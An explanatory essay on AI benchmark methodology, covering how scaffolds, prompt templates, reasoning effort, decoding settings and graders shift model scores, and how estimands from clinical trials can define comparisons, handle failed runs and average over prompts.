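# Defining the comparison target when AI systems have many configurations

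## What a score depends on besides the model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, on which developers and outside evaluators test AI models. Each model usually receives one percentage, which readers use to rank models and follow progress over time. A configuration is everything the evaluator chooses apart from the model and the items, including the wording of the instructions, the software through which the model acts, its parameters and the criteria for a correct answer. A model's score changes with its configuration, so "model A beats model B" has no definite meaning until someone states which configurations the comparison covers and how it combines their scores.

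### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions, has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and scores higher by using fewer actions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to the test's organizer, ARC Prize, whose announcement appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. So Astra's most quoted score is 21 points higher than Fable's, but Astra trails by almost 9 points when both models use the standard setup.

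ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of models, lists a second score for Fable 5.2, 97.72%, beside 100.00% for GPT-6.2. The table doesn't include the setup behind each figure, but 97.72% is far above Fable's standard score, so ARC Prize almost certainly ran Fable in an adapted setup as well. Comparing the two models in adapted setups reduces Astra's lead to 2.3 points.

The two setups differ in their scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, manages its context and controls when it stops. (ARC Prize and many others call this a harness.) ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 report on an earlier Astra, describes both. The Standard scaffold is a minimal interface, identical for every company's models, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter scaffold keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and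 uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so the model can keep using it. ARC Prize uses the Standard scaffold to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its own developer's context-management features.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers:

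| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort moves the score by 45 points in the left column but only by about 3 in the right, where the top setting is not the best one. The effect of one part of a configuration evidently depends on the others, so a test that varies one part and holds the rest fixed may not carry over to another scaffold. The headline scores in ARC Prize's report, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in effort as well as scaffold, because the first comes from max effort and the second from high. With both at max effort, the scaffold alone accounts for a difference of 35.9 points.

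### The layers of a configuration

The prompt template is the fixed wording and layout around each test item. It may include instructions to reason first, or to end with a letter in a set format. Many models also accept a system message, a standing instruction placed before the question. The scaffold adds little to these on a plain question-and-answer test. On agent benchmarks, where the model edits code or operates a computer over many steps, the scaffold supplies the tools. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that the scaffold mattered more on agent benchmarks than any other part of the setup.

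Decoding settings control how output is chosen from the model's probabilities. At each step, a language model assigns a number $z_i$ to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program draws token $i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 1, while higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. Two other settings exclude the least likely tokens before the draw. The top_k setting keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

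Reasoning effort usually comes with a budget that caps tokens, time or money. If the cap is too low, the model stops mid-answer, and the evaluator records a failure that has little to do with the model's ability.

Because the program draws tokens at random, two runs over the same items can give different answers. A number called the seed fixes those draws. The seed is more a property of the single run than of the configuration, and some model providers do not let the evaluator set it.

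A score can also depend on the serving provider, the company that hosts the model. Several providers may host the same openly downloadable model with different software and hardware, and some cut answers off at a lower token limit than they advertise.

The last factor is the grader, which turns an answer into a score. For multiple-choice tests, it is typically a short pattern-matching program that looks for a letter, and it marks a correct answer wrong if the pattern doesn't cover the answer's format. Coding benchmarks run the model's code against tests. Other benchmarks use a second language model, either to grade answers, as on the factual quiz SimpleQA, or to play a customer talking to the tested model, as on tau-bench. Epoch AI notes that the choice of this second model can shift the score considerably.

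The items can differ between evaluations that use the same benchmark. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure issues.

### What a model name covers

Model names also need care, because developers update a model and keep most of its name. In ARC Prize's table, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test in the series, and a snapshot from five weeks later, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, scores 78.1%. A version number can also cover several products. GPT-5.6 is a family with the members Sol, Terra and Luna, but the table gives it a single row, with 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. A later snapshot of Luna has its own row, with 59.6%, so "GPT-5.6 scores 92.5%" is false for at least one product sold under that name.

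Differences in effort level are easier to miss. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at max effort and 88.3% at high. On ARC-AGI-3 it reports only a high-effort result, 30.16%, because time was short. The *Results* table puts the 90.4% and the 30.16% in one row under "Claude Opus 5", although they come from different effort levels. Effort can also change which model ranks first. Mowshowitz reports that on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks, Fable 5.2 leads at max effort but ties with its rivals at 62 points one effort level lower.

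The cleanest convention is to use "model" for one dated snapshot and to count effort as part of the configuration. ARC Prize's testing policy is close to this. Each new model gets a configuration file that specifies the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits.

### The score as a function

Write $Y(m,c,i,r)$ for the mark that model $m$ gets in configuration $c$ on item $i$ in run $r$. On most benchmarks it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A published score is typically the average over the $n$ items in one run, or in a few:

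$$\bar{Y}(m,c,r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y(m,c,i,r).$$

Averaging over all the runs that could have happened removes the luck of the draw and leaves $S(m,c)$, the expected score of model $m$ in configuration $c$ on those items. For a given set of models and configurations this splits into four parts:

$$S(m,c)=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_c+\gamma_{mc}.$$

The first part, $\mu$, is the overall average. The main effect of the model, $\alpha_m$, is how far that model's average over the configurations lies above or below $\mu$. The main effect of the configuration, $\beta_c$, is how much easier or harder that configuration makes the test, on average across models. The remainder, $\gamma_{mc}$, is the model-by-configuration interaction, which is present when changing the configuration helps some models more than others.

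Now subtract the scores of two models, A and B, in the same configuration:

$$S(A,c)-S(B,c)=(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)+(\gamma_{Ac}-\gamma_{Bc}).$$

The term $\beta_c$ has dropped out. A configuration that adds ten points to everybody leaves every gap as it was, and if all the interactions were zero, A would lead B by the same margin everywhere. Only the interaction can change the order. (This holds while both models share a configuration. If A runs in one and B in another, $\beta_c$ no longer cancels, and an easier configuration can put the weaker model on top.)

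The ARC-AGI-3 scores fill a two-by-two table, on the assumption that Fable's higher figure does come from an adapted run:

| | Standard | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.0 | 97.7 | 18.7 |
| Astra minus Fable | −8.7 | +2.3 | 11.0 |

The adapted setup adds 24.2 points on average. This is the effect of the configuration, and it doesn't show which model is ahead. Averaged over both setups, Astra trails Fable by 3.2 points. The 11.0 in the corner is the interaction, the amount by which Astra gained more than Fable. To get the gap in each setup, subtract half the interaction from Astra's average gap for the standard setup (−3.2 − 5.5 = −8.7) and add it for the adapted one (−3.2 + 5.5 = +2.3). Two models change places between setups whenever half the interaction is larger than the average gap between them, so a small interaction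 is enough to reverse the order of two models with similar average scores.

Fable started at 79 in this table and could gain at most 21 points, so once Astra had gained 29.7, some interaction between model and setup was bound to appear. A rank reversal is harder to attribute to the scale, because no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can remove it. But this reversal depends on a 2.3-point gap, and the earlier Astra's scores in the Provider Adapter varied by 3.2 points when only effort changed. It is safer to conclude that Fable's clear lead in the standard setup disappears in the adapted one than that Astra is the better player there. The adapted configuration also differs between rows, because each developer has its own context-management features.

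Public comparisons of two models in two scaffolds often lack one of the four scores. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official scaffold, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then ran Sol in its own scaffold, where it scored 38.3%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to retained reasoning and compaction. It describes the gain as a tripling, which puts OpenAI's own starting score near 13%, not 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's old 30.2%. Without a score for Opus 5 with comparable features, nobody could tell how much of Sol's gain was specific to Sol and how much any model would have got. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, granted that different settings for different providers raise "a potential parity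 issue" but found it acceptable provided that the settings and the cost are clear.

### Four libraries, one benchmark

Scaffolds do a lot in games that run for hundreds of moves. GPQA Diamond, by contrast, consists of 198 difficult science questions with four answer options each, and an evaluator decides almost nothing except the template and the decoding settings. In December 2025, Epoch AI compared how four widely used software libraries run the benchmark.

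| Library | Prompt template | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer, lists the options, then starts the model on step-by-step reasoning | None | 0.0 for models reached through an API |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Instructions first: think step by step, end with the letter in a set format | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
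| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Question and options first, then a request for a letter | None | 1.0 from the command line |
| Groq's openbench | Like simple-evals, but without the request to think step by step | A one-line "helpful assistant" message | 0.5 |

No two rows match, although two of the libraries come from the same company. A score described only as "GPQA Diamond, default settings" could have come from any of these libraries.

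Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly downloadable model, at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures to see whether these settings matter. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about 12 questions out of 198, and the differences were not statistically significant. For a model that answers about 77% of the questions correctly, the standard error of one run's score is $\sqrt{0.77\times0.23/198}$, or 3 points. The difference between two such scores, treated as independent, has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so it would have to exceed roughly 8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the settings question by question, or averaging more runs, would make somewhat smaller differences detectable. But a gap between the highest and lowest of several settings is weaker evidence than the same gap between two settings chosen in advance, since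 the extremes differ even when only chance separates them. Epoch AI saw a similar spread in scores when it repeated a single implementation.

The result is somewhat reassuring. Epoch AI also found that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs, and it judges that the prompt now has little effect on reasoning models in simple tests like this one, though it used to matter more. But the experiment could have missed an effect of five or six points, and leading models' scores often differ by less than that. It also varied the settings for only one model, gpt-oss, so it could at best have shown that gpt-oss scores higher in some settings than in others. The choice of library can change which of two models scores higher only if it affects them differently, and measuring that requires running at least a second model in the same settings.

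## The estimand: stating which quantity is compared

An evaluator who runs a second model in the same settings can still turn the scores into a verdict in several ways. Suppose the evaluator runs two invented models, A and B, on a benchmark of 100 items. Both models run in the same two configurations, enough times that luck no longer affects the scores.

| | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 | Equal average | Best | Worst |
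|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| B | 72 | 70 | 71 | 72 | 70 |
| A minus B | +8 | −10 | −1 | +8 | −10 |

A wins on its best score and in configuration 1. B wins on the equal average, on the worst score and in configuration 2. More runs wouldn't change this, because the four scores are already exact. The evaluator has to choose the quantity to compare, which statisticians call the estimand.

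### Estimand, estimator and estimate

An estimand is the exact quantity a study aims to learn. An estimator is the method that computes it from data, and an estimate is the result. An evaluator might want a model's average score over 500 prompt templates (the estimand), run the model with 20 random templates and average the results (the estimator), and get 71.3% (the estimate). Another 20 templates would give another estimate of the same estimand. If the evaluator wanted the model's best score over the 500 templates, 71.3% would not be an appropriate estimate, because it estimates the average.

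Drug regulators have turned this distinction into a procedure. The International Council for Harmonisation, in which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards, endorsed a text on estimands in November 2019, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later issued it as guidance. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) describes an estimand by five attributes: the treatments compared, the population of patients, the variable measured for each patient, how intercurrent events are handled, and the summary that compares the treatments, such as a difference in means. Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. For example, a patient may stop taking the drug, start another one, or die.

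Trial planners are supposed to define the objective first, then the estimand, and then the estimator. The FDA warns against letting the data collection or the method of analysis determine the estimand. This mistake is easy to make in AI evaluation. Anyone who runs a benchmark with a library's default settings and reports the result as the model's score has let those settings determine the estimand.

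The guidance also reserves the term "sensitivity analysis" for checks that keep the estimand fixed and vary the assumptions behind the estimator. By that standard, trying configuration 2 "to check robustness" after reporting configuration 1 is not a sensitivity analysis, because the second score has a different estimand. B's lead in configuration 2 therefore doesn't make A's lead in configuration 1 an error.

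Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted the framework to machine learning. Their estimand has four components: the scope (the population of cases that the evaluation is about), the way evaluators acquire and handle data, the metric, and the aggregation of the metric over the scope. They also define rank reversal formally. Write $\varphi(A)$ and $\varphi(B)$ for the true values of the chosen quantity and $\hat\varphi(A)$ and $\hat\varphi(B)$ for their estimators. The probability of a rank reversal is then

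$$P\big(\operatorname{rank}\{\hat\varphi(A),\hat\varphi(B)\}\neq\operatorname{rank}\{\varphi(A),\varphi(B)\}\big),$$

the chance that the evaluation puts the two models in the wrong order.

This chance can be high even when the estimator is right on average. Binette and Reiter trained a linear regression and a decision tree on 2,000 examples to predict house prices in Californian census areas. They estimated each model's error by leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds back one example at a time and predicts it from the rest. Over many repetitions, the estimated squared error averaged 4.00 for the linear model and 0.553 for the tree, against true values of 4.02 and 0.553. Yet the linear model, which is far worse, had the lower estimated error in 75.3% of repetitions. Its predictions are extremely inaccurate for a few unusual areas, with some house prices in the negative millions, and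 a sample of 2,000 can easily miss those areas.

The definition only works once someone has fixed $\varphi$. If the estimand is the equal average, B leads A by a point, and an evaluator who runs only configuration 1 will report a lead for A every time. The probability of rank reversal is close to 1. If the estimand is the score in configuration 1, the same data give a probability close to 0. (The term also has a looser sense, a change in which of two models scores higher when the configuration or the estimand changes. In that sense A and B reverse although nobody has estimated anything badly.)

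### The configuration as part of the treatment

Items on a benchmark correspond to patients in a trial, and the model in its configuration corresponds to the treatment they receive.

| Attribute in E9(R1) | Counterpart on a benchmark | Component in Binette and Reiter |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A model in a configuration | None |
| Population | The items | Scope |
| Variable | The mark on one item | Metric |
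| Intercurrent events | Refusals, timeouts, provider errors | Data acquisition and handling |
| Summary | Usually the average over items | Aggregation |

Binette and Reiter name the subject of the evaluation in a separate step, before defining the estimand. The subject can be a trained model or a whole machine learning system, so a careful evaluator could include the configuration in it, but none of the four components requires this. For language models, they treat prompt templates as a matter of scope and suggest defining the task by a probability distribution over prompts. This makes sense for the different wordings users might type, but less so for a scaffold or a level of reasoning effort, because those are part of the system being tested, not the questions.

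*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) has the same gap. Its general formula for evaluation is to select items, score the model on each, and aggregate the scores. The scoring function takes a model and an item as inputs, but not a configuration.

Trial planners fill the corresponding gap by describing the treatment in full, as in the FDA guidance's example "intervention A added to background therapy B, dosed as required". Under that description, a change in the dose of B is part of the treatment. If the planners had written only "intervention A", the same change would be an intercurrent event that needed its own rule. Similarly, "model A in scaffold X, with as many tokens as it needs" includes the token budget in the treatment, while "model A" leaves it unspecified.

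*What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a case of model and scaffold acting together. When a model sent a badly formed request, the software rejected it with a message naming the missing fields. One model then resent the same faulty request four times, while another responded with four new faulty versions. The study concludes that a benchmark with fixed rejection messages and parsing rules is "measuring the pair rather than the model".

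Epidemiologists call this the problem of multiple versions of treatment. Each surgeon performs a different version of surgery, for example, so a patient's outcome "under surgery" may have no single value until someone names the surgeon. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write $Y(a,k)$ for the outcome under treatment $a$ in version $k$. They call the pair a regime. They use "policy" for a treatment together with the rule that assigns its versions. "GPT-6 Astra in the Standard scaffold at max effort" is a regime, and "GPT-6 Astra as its customers run it" is a policy. Each treatment can have its own set of versions, so the framework can include scaffolds that work with only one company's models.

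VanderWeele and Hernan give two reasons to care about the average over surgeons. A patient may not get to choose the surgeon, and the best surgeon can't operate on everybody. The first reason also applies to people who use a model through a product and can't control its system message. The second is weaker for AI, because any number of users can run the same scaffold at once if they can pay for it.

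An analyst can also fix the distribution of versions in advance. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss a study of how much heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. In one scenario, people who currently exercise less do exactly 30 minutes. In another, each of them exercises for as long as a randomly chosen similar person who already does at least 30 minutes. Both scenarios fit the description "at least 30 minutes", but they define different quantities. A configuration population, which is a declared set of configurations with weights, is also a distribution fixed in advance.

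VanderWeele and Hernan point out that even "better on average" is ambiguous, because the average depends on how people currently assign versions. The treatment with the lower average may have a rarely used version that is better than every version of the other treatment. A is in this situation because its equally weighted average is one point below B's, but its score of 80 in configuration 1 is higher than any of B's scores.

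### One formula for the candidate targets

Recall that $S(m,c)$ is the expected score of model $m$ in configuration $c$, averaged over items and over the luck of individual runs. With weights $q_i$ on the items (usually $1/n$ each) and weights $w_m(c)$ on the configurations, the estimand for one model is

$$\theta(m)=\underset{c\,\sim\,w_m}{G}\big[S(m,c)\big],\qquad S(m,c)=\sum_i q_i\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[Y(m,c,i,r)\big].$$

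$G$ is the rule that combines the scores, such as a mean or a maximum, and the comparison of two models is $\theta(A)-\theta(B)$. The usual targets follow from different choices of $G$ and $w_m$:

| Estimand | Formula | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | $\sum_c w(c)\,S(m,c)$ | 70 | 71 | −1 |
| Best | $\max_c S(m,c)$ | 80 | 72 | +8 |
| Worst | $\min_c S(m,c)$ | 60 | 70 | −10 |
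| Shared configuration 1 | $S(m,c_1)$ | 80 | 72 | +8 |
| Shared configuration 2 | $S(m,c_2)$ | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| Own configuration | $S(m,c_m)$ | 60 or 80 | 70 or 72 | −12 to +10 |

A shared-configuration comparison puts all the weight on the same configuration for both models. An own-configuration comparison puts all of each model's weight on the configuration its developer chooses, which may differ between the models. The weights affect the maximum and minimum only by determining which configurations are in the set.

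The average depends directly on the weights. If configuration 1 has weight $w$ and configuration 2 has weight $1-w$, then A scores $60+20w$, B scores $70+2w$, and A's lead is $18w-10$. A wins when $w$ exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. Suppose an evaluator adds two rewordings of configuration 1, which get the same scores, and weights all four entries equally. This raises $w$ to 75% and gives A a lead of 3.5 points, even if the evaluator didn't intend to favor A.

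The own-configuration row contains a range because the formula doesn't specify who chooses $c_m$, or how. If both developers find their model's best configuration, both use configuration 1 and A leads by 8. If B's developer recommends configuration 2, A's lead grows to 10. If only A's developer chooses badly, A trails by 12. The estimand therefore includes the rule for choosing $c_m$, such as using the developer's published default or the best configuration found in a search with a stated budget.

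The order of operations also matters. The "best" row averages over items and then takes the maximum, which corresponds to a user who settles on one configuration. Someone could instead pick the better configuration for each item and then average. Suppose A's answers never vary between runs. The second method still gives 80 if A solves nothing in configuration 2 that it misses in configuration 1, but it gives 100 if the 20 items A misses in configuration 1 are all different from the 40 it misses in configuration 2. Published scores for "the best of several configurations" could have been computed either way.

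### Failed runs

Some runs produce no answer to grade, because the model refuses, time runs out or the provider's server returns an error. These events correspond to intercurrent events in clinical trials, and the FDA's strategies for handling those apply here almost unchanged.

| Strategy | In a trial | For a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Composite variable | Stopping because of side effects counts as treatment failure | The failure counts as a wrong answer |
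| Treatment policy | The outcome counts, whatever else the patient took | The final answer counts, including after a retry that is part of the product |
| Hypothetical | The outcome if the event had not happened | The evaluator reruns the item to find out |
| While on treatment | Symptoms up to the moment of stopping | Partial credit for progress before the timeout |
| Principal stratum | Only patients who could tolerate the drug | Only items that both models would answer |

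Suppose that in configuration 1, 12 of B's 28 misses were provider errors, while A had none. If errors count as wrong answers, B scores 72 and A leads by 8. If the evaluator leaves out the 12 items, B scores 72 out of 88, or 81.8%, which is higher than A's 80%. If the evaluator reruns them and B solves 6, B scores 78 and A leads by 2. Leaving items out gives the same result as rerunning them only when the failures hit items that are no harder than the rest, which is doubtful for timeouts in particular. Without a rerun, the evaluator can say only that B's score without errors would be between 72 and 84.

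In practice, failed calls can be frequent enough that how they are classified matters. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests language models as judges of other texts. In one part, 1,000 calls to Anthropic's Sonnet produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed responses. A program that counts refusals as malformed responses would report that Sonnet failed to follow the format in 41.7% of calls. If refusals are excluded, the rate is 22.4%.

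Failures also tend to concentrate in a few models. In one run of *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, 860 of 36,227 responses (2.4%) failed and received zero. Ministral Reasoning accounted for 757 of these failures. Claude Fable 5 had 47, all caused by safety guardrails.

The case for counting failures to answer as wrong is strongest where a model could gain by abstaining. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts all such failures as wrong, including technical errors. This keeps the number of items the same for every model and stops a model from raising its accuracy by skipping hard questions. A user who needs an answer is also no better off with a refusal than with a mistake. But the resulting score reflects more than ability. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o refused 2% of medical questions in Zulu and none in English,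 and warns that such differences may come from the provider's policies. Someone who wants to know what a model could do for a determined attacker would be wrong to assume that a model that refuses a task is unable to do it.

*Mizan* (2026), a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic, distinguishes temporary failures from refusals. Its evaluators retry temporary failures, count consistent refusals as wrong and report the refusals separately. This resembles the FDA's distinction between intercurrent events, which belong in the estimand, and missing data, which someone meant to collect but didn't. A server outage causes missing data. A timeout could do the same or be an intercurrent event, depending on whether the time limit is part of the treatment. Mizan's first attempt has a limit of 2,048 tokens, but a retry after an empty answer has a limit of 8,192. A model that runs out of room therefore gets a larger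 budget than one that answers at once, so the benchmark measures performance under the policy "2,048 tokens, then 8,192 if needed".

Other evaluators report more than one quantity. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) compares software frameworks on the validity of the first response and on validity within a fixed number of calls. It keeps failed calls in the denominator, which it calls the "intention-to-run denominator" after the intention-to-treat principle in medicine. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), a paper on models that sort search results, scores refused queries as 0 in every table but one, which excludes them. On one of its test sets, a model refused 17.5% of the queries, so the two rules can give quite different scores.

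Failures that affect both systems equally distort a comparison less. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), the same five items timed out in both scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, so they did not affect the difference between the scaffolds. One scaffold had up to three more timeouts at a given effort level, which did affect the difference.

Benchmarks can give every item to every model and record which items they all answer, whereas a patient in a clinical trial usually gets only one treatment, so nobody can observe who would have tolerated both. *JudgeSense* rechecked its results on the 187 of 250 items that all three judges had answered, and its estimates barely changed. Refusals can vary from run to run, so even this subset is partly a matter of chance.

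The description of the estimand should include whichever rule evaluators adopt. Binette and Reiter give the example of a system that groups patents by inventor. Human annotators had started from the system's predictions and corrected the obvious errors, so the score measured agreement with a corrected version of those predictions. They argue that the evaluation should have stated this agreement as its target, instead of mentioning a possible bias among the caveats. "Accuracy on the items the model answered" is likewise a good estimand, as long as evaluators don't shorten it to "accuracy".

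### A fixed list or a sample

A score of 77% can describe a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark or on all questions like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), applies the distinction to 22 models on three benchmarks.

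The two estimands can have the same estimate, but their uncertainty differs. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers item $i$ correctly, and $\bar p$ the average of these probabilities. The variance of a single right-or-wrong mark splits in two:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)+\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The first term comes from the model's inconsistency on the same item, and the second from differences between items. Both terms contribute to the uncertainty in generalized accuracy, because another benchmark would have contained other items, but only the first contributes to the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. The standard error of 3 points for a 77% score on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions used the full left-hand side, so it is right for generalized accuracy. If the model always solves the same 77% of the questions and always misses the others, its benchmark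 accuracy has no uncertainty after one run. Repeated runs shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged.

According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The report favors estimating generalized accuracy with mixed models, a regression method.

The same distinction applies to configurations as to items. If the two configurations of A and B are the only two that a company would ever use, the average gap is exactly one point in B's favor. If they are instead a random sample from thousands of possible prompt templates, the observed gaps of +8 and −10 still average −1, but the standard error is 9 points. With only two observations, the usual 95% interval extends about 114 points to either side, so the data don't show which system is better across the wider population.

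Whether to compare systems separately under each setting or average over settings depends on the part of the configuration. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, propose a rule for deciding this before seeing any results. If the setting is named in the reported result, as in "two-shot accuracy" (accuracy with two solved examples in the prompt), it is a protocol, and each protocol gets its own comparison. If the setting isn't named and one choice could stand in for another, as with the wording of instructions or the order of answer options, the choices are replicates and the evaluator averages over them. When in doubt, Li and Ni advise treating a setting as a protocol, because averaging over two protocols that disagree can hide a reversal, while separating them unnecessarily only reduces statistical power somewhat. Their statistical guarantees cover only the 16 prompts on their fixed list.

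### The objection that a model has one true capability

A simpler view is that a model has one capability in, say, science questions, and every configuration measures it with some error, just as a thermometer's readings vary slightly even when the room has a single temperature. The task is then to reduce the error. Educational testers work in a similar way. They assume a hidden trait, such as mathematical reasoning ability, and use a statistical model to estimate it from a person's answers. NIST presents estimates of "latent" capability as one benefit of its method.

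If each configuration shifted every model's score by the same amount, there would be no model-by-configuration interaction, and the average, best, worst and shared-configuration estimands would all give the same gap between A and B. The choice of estimand therefore matters mainly when configurations affect models differently, which can be tested.

For some pairs of models, the choice of prompt reverses which one scores higher. Li and Ni tested small language models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no examples, but Qwen2-1.5B led by 16.6 points when it contained two solved examples. Both gaps remained clear of zero after a correction for the number of comparisons, so noise is not a plausible explanation. Averaging the two settings would give Qwen2-1.5B a 6.4-point lead and hide the reversal.

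They found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, or about 6%, so the evidence doesn't show that most rankings are unstable. The models were also small. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports larger effects on single scores. The same model can score anywhere from almost zero to about 90%, depending on choices such as the question format and the permitted answer length.

Someone who thinks a model has a single capability can fairly reply that these scores are faulty measurements and an evaluator should discard them. Most of Li and Ni's reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B, and its drop on ARC-Easy disappears when the two examples are presented as earlier turns of a conversation instead of as one block of text. Likewise, a score that is near zero because the answer was cut off is not evidence about ability.

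I think that is often correct, but throwing out a configuration changes the population of configurations, so the defender needs a reason. One possible reason is that capability means what a model can do when nothing interferes. Then the "true" capability is close to the best-score estimand, and A is more capable than B. If capability instead means what remains after errors average out, it is the mean over some population of configurations, and B is ahead at equal weights. Li and Ni take the second view and define the target value of a measurement as its mean over the population of replicates.

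More items from the same configuration won't help, because even a million items in configuration 1 would only confirm that A leads by 8 there. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) makes the same point about a different measurement, which looks inside models for signs that they recognize a test. The models' ranking changed with the prompt, and the paper calls this "a stronger statement than noise" because averaging over prompts can repair the comparison, but averaging over more items can't.

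The objection also has a philosophical version. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl disputes the claim that the effect of obesity is ill-defined unless we specify how people gain or lose the weight. He says body mass index may be a crude proxy, but difficulties of measurement have no bearing on whether the effect of obesity itself is well defined. Similarly, one could argue that capability may be real even though every benchmark score is a crude proxy for it. This possibility is hard to exclude because, as Harding and Sharadin note in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, researchers had built a whole field of capability evaluations without examining what having a capability means.

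But Pearl also grants that obesity would ideally be described by a vector of many factors. If capability is like that, with one number for how well a model handles terse prompts, another for long tasks, and so on, it can be real and well defined and still fail to rank two models. When A scores higher on some of the numbers and B on others, whether "A is more capable than B" is true again depends on the weights.

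## Averaging over a set of prompts

Choosing the weights is easier for an evaluator who knows who will use the model. Many people who type questions into a chatbot never try other wordings, and a small company may build a product on the first prompt template that seems to work. For these users, the relevant measure is the weighted average $\sum_c w(c)\,S(m,c)$, where $c$ runs over the prompt templates that people like them write and the rest of the configuration stays fixed. If the weights match how often people use each template, the average is the probability that the model answers a random item correctly for a random user. A company that can test fifty templates and keep the best one needs the highest score instead of the average.

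A leads B by $18w-10$ points, where $w$ is the weight of configuration 1, so A wins only if $w$ is above 10/18, or about 0.56. Suppose the two configurations are two prompt templates, and a company's logs show that 40% of its users write prompts like the first. B is then the better choice by 2.8 points. If the share is 70%, A is better by 2.6 points. If the company can only narrow the share to between 50% and 60%, it can't tell which model is better for its users, however many items it runs.

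An evaluator who reports an average over prompts has to state which templates the set contains and what weight each one gets. If the evaluator runs only some of them, they also have to state how those were sampled. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark of multi-document tasks, specifies all of this in its code, which lists the permitted values for five features of the prompt and creates each evaluation set by picking values uniformly at random.

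Drawing templates at random adds sampling error. If both models run on the same $k$ templates, and the gap between them has standard deviation $s$ across templates, the average gap has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{k}$. The gaps of +8 and −10 between A and B have a standard deviation of 12.7. If these gaps are typical, it takes about 160 templates to reduce the standard error to one point.

### From one template to many

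Early evidence that a single template is not enough came from formatting changes that few people would expect to matter. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats for the same task by varying the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the punctuation and spacing around them, and the numbering of answer options. They drew ten formats for each of 53 tasks and found a median difference of 7.5 points between the best and worst formats. The largest difference, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

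Prompt formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least that much in a different format 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals.

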